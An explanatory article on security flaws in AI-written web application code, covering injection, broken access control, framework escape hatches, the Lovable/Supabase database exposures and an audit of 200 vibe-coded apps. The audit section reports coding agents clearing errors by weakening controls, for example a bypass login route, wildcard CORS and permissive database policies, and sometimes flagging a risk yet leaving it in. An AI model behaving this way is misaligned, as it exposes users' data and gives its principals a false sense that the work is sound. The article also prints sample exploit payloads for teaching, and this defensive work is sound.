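# Security mistakes in AI-written web application code, and how far types, tests and framework defaults catch them

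## What happens inside a web application, and what is a footgun?

A web application is a program that runs on a server, receives requests from browsers and sends back pages or data. Online shops and booking systems work this way, and most keep their records in a database that outsiders can reach only through the application's code. Coding agents now write whole web applications. These agents are language models that read and edit files, run commands and work through a programming task in many steps. Some of the code they write does everything the user asked for but handles requests in a way that lets one customer read another customer's records.

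### The life of a request

When a customer logs in to a repair company's website and clicks on one of their jobs, number 42, the browser sends the server a short text message called an HTTP request. It begins with a method (GET to read something, POST to send something new) and an address such as `/jobs/42`. Further lines carry cookies, small pieces of text that the browser stores for the site and returns with each request. If the customer has filled in a form, its contents follow in the body. *Client-server overview*, a guide on Mozilla's documentation site MDN, prints such requests in full. One of them has a cookie containing a `sessionid`, which the server uses to identify the logged-in user.

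On the server, a web framework receives the request. A framework is a library that supplies the standard parts of a web application, such as routing, database access and page templates. It looks up the request in a list of routes, each of which pairs a method and an address pattern with a function called a handler. For example, the pattern `/jobs/:id` matches `/jobs/42`, and the handler receives 42 as the value of `id`. The handler queries the database, turns the result into a page or plain data, and returns a response with a status code, such as 200 for success, 404 if the requested item does not exist, or 403 if the user has no right to see it.

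Before the handler runs, the request usually passes through functions called middleware. Express is a small, popular framework for JavaScript servers, and its *Using middleware* page describes an application as "essentially a series of middleware function calls". Each function can end the exchange by sending a response, or call `next()` to pass the request along. A login check is typically middleware. It looks up the session cookie and either attaches the user to the request and calls `next()`, or answers with status 401. Programmers can attach middleware to the whole application, to one route, or to a router, which is a group of routes. Middleware on a router runs only for requests that enter that router.

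The login check performs authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorisation decides whether that person is allowed to do what they are requesting. The most common form is an ownership check (does job 42 belong to this customer?), and another is a role check (is this person an administrator?). Logging in works in much the same way everywhere, so a programmer can get nearly all of authentication from a library. Authorisation depends on the rules of the particular business, so somebody has to write those rules into the application.

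All of these checks have to happen on the server, because nothing in a request proves that it came from the application's own pages. MDN warns that users can change the parameters in an address and resubmit them. They can also change form fields, including hidden ones, or write a script that sends any method, address, cookie and body they like. Showing an "export" button only to administrators therefore doesn't stop other users from sending the export request. The benchmark *BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models write the server side of applications, partly because a single successful attack there can affect every user, however careful those users are with their own machines.

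### One application with three mistakes

Here are parts of the repair company's application, written in Express. The name `requireLogin` stands for the login middleware described above.

Mistake A is in the search page.

```ts
app.get('/jobs/search', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const text = req.query.text as string;
  const jobs = await db.query(
    "SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer_id = " + req.user.id +
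    " AND title LIKE '%" + text + "%'");
  res.json(jobs);
});
```

The handler pastes the search text into a query in SQL, the language of most databases. If customer 7 searches for "boiler", the database looks for that customer's jobs with "boiler" in the title. If customer 7 searches for `' OR 1=1 --`, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE customer_id = 7 AND title LIKE '%' OR 1=1 --%'
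```

The attacker's quotation mark closes the search text early. The condition `1=1` is true for every row, and the two hyphens turn the rest of the query into a comment, so the response contains every customer's jobs. With a longer string, the attacker can often read other tables too, including the one with the passwords. This is injection, an attack in which input meant as data runs as part of a query, page or command. Programmers usually prevent it with a placeholder. They write `title LIKE $2` and pass the search text separately, so the database never treats it as SQL.

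Mistake B is in the page for a single job, and here the query does use a placeholder.

```ts
app.get('/jobs/:id', requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const job = await db.query(
    "SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE id = $1", [req.params.id]);
  res.json(job);
});
```

The route requires a login, but the code doesn't check that the job belongs to the logged-in customer. Any customer can change 42 to 43 in the address bar and read a stranger's job, including the name, the street address and perhaps a note about where the spare key is. A short script can collect all the jobs. The attacker needs an account, but anyone can get one if the site has open sign-up. Adding `AND customer_id = $2` to the query, with `$2` set to the logged-in customer's number, fixes this.

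Mistake C concerns where a route sits.

```ts
app.get('/admin/export', exportAllJobs);

const admin = express.Router();
admin.use(requireLogin, requireRole('admin'));
admin.get('/customers', listCustomers);
app.use('/admin', admin);
```

The router named `admin` checks login and role for every request that enters it. The export route's address begins with `/admin`, but the programmer attached the route to the application itself, above the router. Express works through routes in the order the code lists them, so `exportAllJobs` responds before the request reaches the role check. Anyone who knows or guesses the address can download the whole job table without an account. If the same line were at the bottom, the code would look almost the same, but the router would check the request first and refuse anyone without an account.

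*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes something close to mistake C in a live application. A vibe-coded application is one that a coding agent has written almost entirely from plain-language requests, with little human review. The agent had written middleware that requires an access key and attached it to a new router. Eleven older handlers, including one that transcribes audio, remained outside that router and still answered requests without a key.

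In daily use, the repair company would see only one symptom of these mistakes. A search for "O'Brien" fails because mistake A lets the apostrophe break the query. Customers can still find and open their jobs, and the administrator's export still downloads. Deng and colleagues use the term "hidden security rules" for requirements that a user's request doesn't state, such as checking permissions on the server or scrambling passwords before storing them. Leaving one out often has no effect that a user can see.

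Security researchers have standard names for such mistakes, and most measurements use them. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is a public catalogue of weakness types published by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that can contribute to a vulnerability under certain circumstances. Each entry has a descriptive name and a number, which does not indicate rank. Mistake A is CWE-89, SQL injection. Mistakes B and C both fit the broad CWE-284, improper access control. The narrower CWE-863 covers programs that perform an authorisation check incorrectly.

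The OWASP Top 10 is much coarser. OWASP, a software security foundation, sorts 248 of the 968 CWE entries into ten categories of risk. The eighth edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), ranks Broken Access Control first and Injection fifth. Broken Access Control includes mistakes B and C, and Injection includes mistake A. Eight of the ten categories come from test data on more than 2.8 million applications. Practitioners voted for the other two because the data mostly reflect what tools can test for automatically. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, recounts that mistake B had its own category, "Insecure Direct Object References", before OWASP merged it into Broken Access Control. Many people still use the old name.

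### What a coding agent does

A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and checks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message.

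Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to fix failing tests: Claude runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits them, and runs the tests again. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary turn ends when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context.

So the agent works from the request, the files it has read and the output of its commands. Mistakes A, B and C cause no error message. If the agent writes the job page and then opens job 42 as its owner, it gets job 42 back, as expected. The model may still spot the missing ownership check, since it can reread its code and its training included a lot of writing about security, but no output prompts it to look. If the project had a test that logs in as a different customer and expects a refusal, the test would fail and give the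 agent an error message to act on.

### Kinds of check

Static type checking verifies, before a program runs, that each value is used only in ways its declared kind allows. TypeScript adds this to JavaScript. If an object has a `height` and the programmer types `heigth`, a plain JavaScript program keeps running with the value `undefined`, but the TypeScript checker reports the misspelling before the program runs. After checking, the compiler removes the types and leaves ordinary JavaScript. TypeScript's *The Basics* states that type annotations "never change the runtime behavior of your program".

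Types therefore cannot inspect anything that arrives over the network, as Copes tells beginners in *Start using TypeScript*. In the second line of the search handler, the words `as string` are the programmer's assurance to the checker that the search text will be a string, but nothing forces the sender to supply one. A request for `/jobs/search?text=a&text=b` delivers a list of two strings, and the program keeps running. To refuse such a request, the application needs run-time validation, which is code that examines the actual value when it arrives and rejects it if it has the wrong form.

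Validation also has limits. One BaxBench task is to write a web service that takes an arithmetic expression and returns the result. Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote one in the Python framework FastAPI. Its code declares that the field `expression` must be a string, which FastAPI enforces at run time, and then passes the string to `eval`, a built-in function that runs text as Python code. The types and validation are correct, but the service will run any Python program a stranger sends it, because the program is also a string.

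A functional test automatically checks that an application does what was requested, for example by sending the calculator a sum and checking the answer. An exploit test attacks the running application and reports whether the attack worked. Vero and colleagues' exploit test sent the calculator a series of expressions that start operating-system commands, including `whoami`, which prints the name of the current account. The reply contained "root", the name of the account with full control of the machine. Other attacks in the benchmark inspect what the application leaves behind, for example by searching its database for badly stored passwords. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the application is secure, so Vero and colleagues treat their security scores as an upper bound.

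A static scanner searches source code for known insecure patterns without running it. For mistake A, it might look for a query built by using plus signs to join in parts of a request. Scanners can cover paths through a program that no test runs. But they need explicit support for each language and framework, which is partly why Vero and colleagues preferred real attacks for their benchmark.

### Footguns, defaults and escape hatches

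A footgun is a feature that is easy to use in a way that works but is unsafe. The function `db.query` in the repair company's code is a footgun because it accepts both queries with placeholders and queries pasted together from strings, and both return the right jobs for an ordinary search. `eval` is also a footgun, and the unsafe way is shorter too. In BaxBench, the code for secure calculators had about 15 percent more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the code for insecure ones.

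Whether a slip does harm often depends on a framework default, which is what the framework does unless the programmer specifies otherwise. In Express, a new route is open to everybody, because only the middleware that someone has attached runs before the handler. One misplaced line is therefore enough to cause mistake C. A framework could instead refuse every request to a route until the programmer states who may use it. The same slip would then break the export, and the administrator would report it the same day.

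An escape hatch is a language or framework feature that switches off a check. Many frameworks have a function that marks text as safe HTML, so the browser treats it as part of the page. In TypeScript, the best-known escape hatch is the type `any`, which exempts a value from type checking. Python's counterpart, `Any`, is compatible with every other type. Escape hatches are useful because checkers reject some programs that would run correctly, and because a team moving old JavaScript into TypeScript cannot fix everything at once.

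TypeScript's designers applied the same reasoning to the compiler, which by default writes out a runnable program even when it reports type errors. A guardrail is a mechanism that blocks an unsafe change without relying on someone to notice it. To use the type checker as a guardrail, a team has to switch on the option `noEmitOnError` or otherwise make the build stop. Even then, a coding agent can clear a type error either by correcting the code or by just declaring the value `any`.

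## Which framework mistakes turn working code into a vulnerability?

Web frameworks protect applications against several common attacks, but a programmer or coding agent can still expose data in four ways, usually without breaking the application. They can switch a protection off, forget a check that the framework leaves to them, misjudge where a piece of code runs or who can call it, or rely on another system, usually the database, to enforce an access rule that nobody has written there.

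### Switching a protection off

Suppose a customer of the repair company types a `<script>` tag containing JavaScript into the note on a job. If the application copies the note into a page unchanged, the browser of the employee who opens the job runs that JavaScript with the employee's login. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS). Django (a Python framework), Rails (a Ruby framework) and React (a JavaScript library for building pages) prevent it by escaping text before they insert it. For example, they turn `<` into `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a character instead of reading as the start of a tag.

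Django's `mark_safe`, Rails' `html_safe` and React's `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` let developers insert text that is already HTML without escaping it. `mark_safe` and `html_safe` only label the text as safe, so the framework skips the escaping. They do not clean it, although their names suggest that they do.

```python
# Unsafe: the browser runs any script in the customer's note
return mark_safe("<b>Note:</b> " + job.note)

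# Safe: format_html escapes the note but keeps the bold tags
return format_html("<b>Note:</b> {}", job.note)
```

For a note such as "ring twice", the escaped and unescaped versions produce the same page. The unsafe version can even look like a fix to the agent. If Django's escaping makes `<b>` appear as text on the page, adding `mark_safe` makes the heading bold. In Rails, the safer choice is `sanitize(job.note)`, which keeps harmless tags and removes scripts. In React, `<p>{job.note}</p>` escapes the note. A page that must show formatted text can clean it with a library such as DOMPurify before passing it to `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`.

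Code that bypasses the framework has the same problem. Infinum, a software company that sells penetration tests, asked Google's Gemini Pro for a small project tracker without mentioning security. Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* reports that the page's JavaScript assigned users' text to `innerHTML`, a browser property that inserts HTML without escaping it. As a result, task descriptions, forms and project details could all contain scripts.

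Django also protects forms against cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In this attack, a hostile page can contain a hidden form that cancels a job at the repair company, and a visitor's browser may submit it with their session cookie. Each genuine form carries a secret token that the hostile page can't read, and Django rejects any POST without it, returning status 403. The `@csrf_exempt` decorator turns this check off for one handler.

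```python
@csrf_exempt      # Unsafe: Django accepts the form without a token
def cancel_job(request):
    ...
```

```html
<!-- Safe: the form supplies the token, and the handler needs no exemption -->
<form method="post">{% csrf_token %} ... </form>
```

If an agent leaves out the CSRF token, Django returns an error, which goes away whether the agent adds the token or exempts the view from the check. An exemption is sometimes appropriate. For instance, a payment company's server has no token when it reports a payment, so the handler should verify the company's signature instead. A careless exemption does less damage than it used to, because Django now marks its session cookie `SameSite=Lax`, which tells browsers to leave the cookie out of most POST requests that start on other sites.

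Rails has a similar trap in forms that create or change records. If a handler passes all the submitted fields straight to the database model, Rails raises an error until the programmer lists the permitted ones. Calling `permit!` also prevents the error, but it does so by permitting every submitted field.

```ruby
# Unsafe: a sender can add the field admin=true
User.create(params.require(:user).permit!)

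# Safe: Rails drops every field except these two
User.create(params.require(:user).permit(:name, :email))
```

The sign-up page has no "admin" box, so nobody who tests it in a browser will send that field. Infinum's tracker, written in Express, had an equivalent flaw. Its registration request included `"role": "user"`, and changing the value to `"admin"` gave the new account full admin rights.

Raw queries are another way to bypass a framework's protections. Django and Rails normally build SQL with placeholders, but both accept hand-written SQL for queries that are hard to express otherwise. In Django, `Job.objects.raw("SELECT * FROM jobs WHERE title = %s", [text])` is safe, but joining `text` into the string recreates mistake A, the search page that returned every customer's jobs. Current models seem to avoid this mistake well. *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), from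 the scanner company Invicti, reports far less SQL injection than its researcher had expected in 20,656 applications he generated with various models, though he fully examined only a few dozen by hand.

### Leaving out what the framework does not supply

Ownership checks, such as the one missing from mistake B, are always up to the application. The most reliable habit is to begin the query with the logged-in user. In Rails, with a typical login library:

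```ruby
Job.find(params[:id])                  # Unsafe: finds anybody's job
current_user.jobs.find(params[:id])    # Safe: a stranger's job gives a 404
```

An agent that tests a page with only the owner's account won't notice a missing ownership check. In Infinum's tracker, none of the task and project routes checked ownership, so any logged-in user could read, change or delete everyone's data. The server also identified callers by two headers, `x-user-id` and `x-user-role`, which the sender can set to anything. Infinum's tester wrote that the application "worked exactly as requested".

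A permission check can also cover the wrong thing. Supabase, a company that hosts databases for web applications, lets organisations decide how much of their data its AI features may use. *ANT-2026-Y9HESEM8 · supabase/supabase*, Anthropic's vulnerability report on Supabase's dashboard, describes a handler that received an organisation's name and a project's name as separate values. The handler looked up the organisation's setting and then gave the AI tools access to the project, without checking that the project belonged to that organisation. A user in two organisations could therefore apply the more permissive one's setting to the other's project. A test that used one organisation and its own project would pass, and a reviewer skimming the handler would see a permission check.

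Express leaves out more than ownership. Django and Rails check form tokens in a newly created application, and both send several security headers, which are instructions to the browser in the response. One such header forbids other sites from displaying the page inside a frame, where they could trick users into clicking on its buttons. Express has no form tokens and sends none of these headers unless the programmer adds them. For the headers, most programmers install the package Helmet:

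```ts
const app = express();
app.use(helmet());   // without this line, every page looks the same
```

Adding a content security policy is more likely to cause visible trouble than omitting it. This header tells the browser which scripts it may run, and Helmet's default policy blocks scripts written directly into the page. Buttons that rely on such scripts stop responding. An agent can get them working again by moving the scripts into files or, more quickly, by turning the policy off with `contentSecurityPolicy: false`.

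Applications also have to supply their own signing secret. After a login, many servers give the browser a signed token containing the user's ID and role, and later accept it if the signature is valid. Anyone who knows the secret can sign a token for any user. Invicti's researcher found the string `supersecretkey` in 1,182 of his generated applications. GPT-5 tended to use `supersecretjwt`, and by guessing it he gave an ordinary customer of a restaurant application administrator access. Login still works with a guessable secret, because the tokens pass verification. A safer application reads a long random secret from the server's settings and does not start without it.

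### Mistaking where code runs or who can call it

Older frameworks keep server code and browser code in different files, often in different languages. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, lets programmers mix them. A function marked `'use server'`, called a server action, runs on the server, but a button in the page can call it like a local function. Next.js makes this possible by creating an HTTP endpoint for the function.

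```ts
'use server';

// Unsafe: relies on the page to show the button only to administrators
export async function deleteJob(id: string) {
  await db.query('DELETE FROM jobs WHERE id = $1', [id]);
}
```

```ts
'use server';

// Safe: checks the caller every time
export async function deleteJob(id: string) {
  const user = await getCurrentUser();
  if (user?.role !== 'admin') throw new Error('Not allowed');
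  await db.query('DELETE FROM jobs WHERE id = $1', [id]);
}
```

Next.js gives each action an identifier that is hard to guess, but the browser needs it to make the call, so people can find it in the page's scripts and send a POST request with any job number. The unsafe function doesn't look like a route, and the administrator's button works, so an agent that clicks through the site never makes the direct request.

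The arguments of a server action are as untrustworthy as a form field. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BTRNT5A3 · supabase/supabase* describes the action behind the forms on Supabase's marketing site, which accepted from the browser both the visitor's answers and the configuration for the customer-management service that would receive them. Anthropic suggested looking up the configuration on the server and checking it against a list of known destinations. As in the dashboard case, professional developers maintain this software, so the mistake isn't limited to vibe-coded applications.

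Server secrets can also leak to the browser. Next.js keeps the server's settings out of browser code unless their names begin with `NEXT_PUBLIC_`, in which case it copies their values into the JavaScript that every visitor downloads. Suppose an agent writes browser code that calls a paid map service with `process.env.MAPS_SECRET`. The value is undefined in the browser, so the map stays blank. Renaming the setting to `NEXT_PUBLIC_MAPS_SECRET` makes the map appear but also publishes the secret. The safe fix is to keep the original name, move the call into a handler on the server and have the browser ask that handler for the result.

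Permission checks can be in the wrong place too. A Next.js project can have a single middleware file that runs before its pages, and many programmers put the login check there and nowhere else. In March 2025 Vercel, the company behind Next.js, fixed a flaw (CVE-2025-29927) that let outsiders skip this file. CVE numbers, unlike CWE numbers, identify individual vulnerabilities in specific products.

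Next.js added a header named `x-middleware-subrequest` to its own internal requests to stop middleware from triggering itself in an endless loop. If a request had the right value in that header, Next.js skipped the middleware and went straight to the page. But it didn't check where the header came from, and anyone can add a header to a request. On an unpatched server started with the standard `next start` command, a stranger could therefore open a page that the middleware was supposed to protect.

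An application could have this hole even if its own code was flawless. Visits from a normal browser still led to the login page, as intended. Applications that checked the user again in the handler, or in the function that fetched the data, still refused unauthorized requests. Next.js's developers recommend that all pages reach the database through a small set of functions, each of which checks the caller. This also protects against more ordinary mistakes, such as adding a page whose address doesn't match the pattern in the middleware file.

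### Leaving the access rule to the database

Some applications have hardly any server code of their own. Supabase creates a web API for each database it hosts, and JavaScript in the page can send queries to it directly. The page includes a key that is public by design. An attacker can use the same key to send their own queries, so only the rules inside the database protect the data.

Postgres, the database that Supabase uses, applies two kinds of rule. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that grants decide whether a role may perform an operation on a table at all, and policies decide which rows the operation covers. Visitors without a login have the role `anon`, and logged-in users have the role `authenticated`. A policy works like a `WHERE` condition that Postgres adds to every query. But it has no effect until somebody switches on row-level security for the table, and without it any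 role with a grant can read every row. For the repair company's jobs:

```sql
-- Unsafe: a policy exists, but it lets everybody read every job
alter table jobs enable row level security;
create policy "Read jobs" on jobs for select
  to anon, authenticated
  using (true);
```

```sql
-- Safe: logged-in customers can read only their own jobs
alter table jobs enable row level security;
create policy "Customers read their own jobs" on jobs for select
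  to authenticated
  using ((select auth.uid()) = customer_id);
```

Once the safe policy is in place, it covers every page that queries the table with the customer's login, including pages added later, so a forgotten ownership check in the page does no harm. But if the policy is missing, the whole table is open. Even with a policy in place, a view (a stored query that behaves like a table) ignores the policies of the tables behind it unless its creator specifies otherwise. And because policies select whole rows, a policy that lets visitors see a user's name also reveals a phone number in the same row.

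Agents get especially poor feedback on row-level security mistakes. With row-level security on and no policy yet, a query returns an empty list and no error. The agent sees a blank page, and the unsafe policy `using (true)` fills it. If the page's own query already filters for the current customer's jobs, the result looks right with the unsafe policy, a safe policy or no row-level security at all. Supabase therefore asks developers to test both permitted and forbidden operations for each role, and warns that until those tests pass, "you don't know whether the policies do what you intended".

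### Lovable and CVE-2025-48757

Lovable is a company whose agent builds websites from plain-language requests and often connects them to Supabase. On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, an employee of Replit, a competitor, was looking at Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turns LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. He reports in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) that he changed one of the queries the page sent to its database and received the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses.

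He and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script that opened the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. The script recorded each page's requests to outside services and repeated them with the query changed to request all the data. By the next day it had found 303 unprotected endpoints in 170 projects, about 10 percent of those scanned. The list of projects also came from a Lovable database without row-level security. The script never logged in or went past the home page, so it could have missed other unprotected endpoints.

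Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757*, the technical advisory, that Lovable's applications relied only on row-level security to protect the database, but their policies were missing or too weak. The affected endpoints returned names, phone numbers, payment details and subscriptions. Some also returned keys for Google Maps, Gemini and eBay, which strangers could use at the developer's expense. On some sites, attackers could change the data as well. When Palmer returned to Linkable in May, the policies seemed to work for logged-in users. But when he removed the header that identified him, which made him an anonymous visitor, he could again read everything. He could also insert a record with `payment_status` set to "paid", which bypassed the site's payment system.

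Palmer worked for a rival, but an engineer at Palantir independently reported the same flaw on 14 April. That engineer needed 47 minutes to collect home addresses, personal debts and secret keys from several sites on Lovable's recommendation page, according to *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025).

According to Palmer, Lovable first denied on X that Linkable had a problem. It acknowledged his email of 21 March but didn't respond to its substance. On 24 April it released a security scan that checked whether a table had any policy but not whether the policy was right, so the unsafe policy above would have passed. Albergotti reports that Lovable also told users in April that sites built with its service were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", though it recommended a human review for sensitive data. After Palmer published on 29 May, the company conceded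 that it was "not yet where we want to be".

NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) classifies the flaw as incorrect authorisation and says it let attackers without a login read or write "arbitrary database tables of generated sites". The Spanish cybersecurity institute's listing, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. NIST marks the entry as disputed because Lovable argues that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may be legally sound, but it assumes that customers can judge database policies, and Lovable advertises to people who can't program. Alex Stamos, then head of security at SentinelOne, doubted that even professionals could manage direct database access, telling Albergotti that the "odds of doing it correctly are extremely low".

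The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes a Lovable-built education application whose access check admitted anonymous visitors and blocked logged-in users, exposing 18,697 user records. In this unusual case, a simple test with a logged-in account would probably have revealed the mistake. Loupia's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (2026) covers a September 2026 report by the security firm UpGuard, which could read 16,326 Supabase databases without credentials. More than half contained personal data, and UpGuard blamed applications built by coding agents.

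Two months later the Hamburg firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published an analysis of 34,545 Lovable projects that used Supabase, summarised in KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026). On 24,664 sites, the first page sent database records to visitors who had not logged in. The records included email addresses on 7,403 sites, and individual sites exposed passport numbers, contracts and more than 200,000 chat messages. Other records, such as a shop's price list, are harmless to expose. Crissy Field, which sells security reviews, cautioned that some of the addresses were public contacts or test data and that its sample did not represent all Lovable applications. Lovable said the problem was industry-wide.

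Supabase has changed its defaults. In a review of its security work, Supabase (2026) says that tables created in its dashboard have row-level security from the start. But agents usually create tables with SQL commands, and those tables lacked row-level security unless someone set up an automatic rule. Until 2026 Supabase also gave the `anon` role full grants on every new table. *Tables not exposed to Data and GraphQL API automatically* (Supabase, 2026) announced that these automatic grants would end on 30 May for new projects and 30 October for existing ones, partly because agents now create many tables without human review. Existing tables keep their grants.

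With the new default, a forgotten grant breaks the page, and the agent gets an error message with a command to fix it, such as `GRANT SELECT ON public.your_table TO anon`. If the agent runs that command on a table without row-level security, everyone can read the table again.

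## How common are these mistakes in applications built by AI, and how do they get in?

The Lovable scans tested sites from the outside for one mistake, an open database. Deng and colleagues searched the source code of 200 live vibe-coded applications for every kind of vulnerability. They found at least one in 182 applications (91 percent) and traced each vulnerability through the application's history to work out how it got there.

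### The audit of 200 applications

Vibe-coded applications carry no label, so Deng and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces that two popular agents leave behind. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, keeps its settings in a folder called `.claude`, and Lovable writes its name into the header of the pages it builds. The search returned 74,800 repositories, each holding a project's files and the history of changes to them. The researchers then removed tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and very small or very large projects, which left 38,078.

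A `.claude` folder shows only that somebody used the agent at some point. To find out who wrote the code, the researchers checked the commits, the saved batches of changes that make up a repository's history. Agents often label their commits, for example with "Co-authored-by: Claude". An application counted as vibe-coded if an agent had made the first commit and at least 90 percent of all commits, and had written at least 90 percent of the lines of code. In applications below that threshold, the researchers still found substantial logic written by people. The 9,041 applications that qualified had a median of 8,254 lines of code and a median of just over eight days between the first and last commit.

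Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers picked 200 at random and ran four AI audits on each, using Claude Code and GitHub Copilot with two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped problems that no agent's commit had introduced, which left 2,125. Another agent then checked whether an attacker's input could reach the weak point, and tried to build a harmless attack on the live site. It rejected 838 reports. Two of the researchers independently checked the other 1,287 against the code and the website, and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. Without these last two steps, the total would have been almost 80 percent higher.

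The agents could also have missed vulnerabilities. To check, two outside researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the agents' results, and found nothing new. The agents also found 95.7 percent of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice application that OWASP makes insecure on purpose. That test is weaker than it looks, because the models' training data probably included descriptions of many of those flaws.

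The median vulnerable application had six vulnerabilities. The authors rated 65.77 percent of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as critical or high, the top two of four severity levels. Broken access control, which includes mistakes B and C, was the largest class, with 339 vulnerabilities (28.58 percent). It affected 64 percent of the applications, and about three quarters of the cases were in server code. Injection came second with 199 and authentication failures third with 176. The injection result is compatible with Invicti finding little SQL injection in its generated applications, because OWASP's injection category also includes cross-site scripting, and nearly half of the injection cases were in browser code.

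### The eight failure modes

For each vulnerability, two of the authors read the code, the commits that produced it and any nearby comments, and described in their own words how the vulnerability arose. They then merged these descriptions into eight failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happened | Vulnerabilities | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the request didn't mention | 658 (55.5%) | 58% |
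| Demo-oriented design | The agent planned an insecure shortcut from the start | 174 (14.7%) | 79% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers only some of the places that need it | 110 (9.3%) | 66% |
| Function-fix side effects | The agent fixed an error by weakening a control | 100 (8.4%) | 77% |
| User-dependent security | The agent left a necessary step to the user | 72 (6.1%) | 67% |
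| Forgotten obligations | Nobody returned to a task marked as unfinished | 50 (4.2%) | 90% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something the agent made up | 13 (1.1%) | 62% |
| Insecure instructions | The agent followed an unsafe instruction | 9 (0.8%) | 100% |

More than half of the vulnerabilities break a rule that the user never stated. When the framework doesn't check a rule, such as ownership, the agent has to remember it for every route. Deng and colleagues classify this failure as a gap in knowledge. But when they had agents repeat 70 of the original tasks, the agents sometimes pointed out a risk and then left it in the code.

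Unstated rules also matter when a framework does offer protection. One application wrote a response from an outside service into the page with `document.write`, which, like `innerHTML`, skips the escaping that a page template would have done. The request didn't require a template, and the page looked right with an ordinary response.

Another 110 vulnerabilities arose because a protection didn't reach every place that needed it. The application with eleven unguarded handlers shows how this happens in Express. Simplified, its routes look like this:

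```js
app.use('/api/v1', validateApiKey, v1Router);   // new routes: key required
app.post('/whisper-transcribe', handler);       // old route: open to everybody
```

The key check runs only for addresses that begin with `/api/v1`, so it misses the old handlers, which have other addresses. Anyone who tested the new routes would have seen the server refuse requests without a key, while the old routes worked as before, so nothing suggested that the job was unfinished. Agents also make the opposite mistake, adding a new route without the protection that every existing route has. The export route in mistake C could easily have come about that way.

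In 100 cases, the agent got something working by weakening the control that blocked it. One agent ran into an error in Supabase's login and added a second login route, which bypassed Supabase and accepted credentials written in the code. CORS errors are another typical trigger. Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's responses, and a server uses CORS headers to allow exceptions. If an application's pages and its server have different addresses, the pages can't read the server's data until the server allows their address. Allowing every address also fixes the error, but it lets any other site read the responses too.

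The shortcuts `@csrf_exempt`, `permit!` and `using (true)` can enter an application in the same way. The framework or database correctly refuses a request, and the agent treats the refusal as a bug. These vulnerabilities were more severe than those from unstated rules, perhaps because a control that blocks a feature usually protects something valuable.

Some agents planned the shortcut from the beginning. One application stored users' access tokens for another service in the browser, using a function called `encrypt` that only converted them to Base64, an encoding anyone can reverse. A comment said this was for a demo. In another application, the login route looked up an email address and logged that user in without checking a password. A comment said to add the check once the database had a password field. Nobody did, so anyone who knew a customer's email address could log in as that customer.

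Users sometimes contributed too. One agent wrote copies of the database, including email addresses and hashed passwords, into the project folder. It assumed the user would keep them off GitHub, but the user published them. In another project, the agent was following written instructions when it hid an OpenAI key in the code with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a place or two. One of the 13 hallucinations was a call to an encryption function that doesn't exist. The application's error handling hid the failure, so the application kept storing secrets without effective encryption.

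Deng and colleagues could recognise an insecure instruction only if somebody had saved it in a file or mentioned it in a comment, because repositories usually do not include the user's conversation with the agent. If a user typed "skip the login for now", the code would show only a missing check. The 55.5 percent for unstated rules may therefore include some cases that belong in other rows.

### Limits of the audit

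The 91 percent figure covers open-source applications built with two tools. It may not hold for vibe-coded commercial products whose code is private, because their developers could be more or less careful than hobbyists. The choice of tool seems to matter less. Deng and colleagues analysed the Claude Code and Lovable applications separately and found a similarly high share with vulnerabilities in both groups, with the vulnerability categories ranked in much the same order.

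AI auditors are another possible source of error, especially since Claude Code helped to audit applications that it had written. The checks by two people protect against false alarms, but not against flaws the auditor misses because it shares blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. Any flaws missed this way would make the true figure higher than the reported one. The severity ratings and the decisions about which flaws are exploitable still depend on the two authors' judgement.

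A bigger problem is that the audit has no matched group of applications written by people. A person who built a website in eight days and put it online without a review might do just as badly. The share of applications found to have "at least one" vulnerability also rises as auditors look harder, and few small websites ever undergo four separate audits. Deng and colleagues report broken access control in 64 percent of their applications, compared with 3.74 percent in OWASP's data, but they warn against comparing the two figures directly. OWASP's data come largely from automated tests, which are poor at detecting missing ownership checks.

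### Comparisons with human-written code

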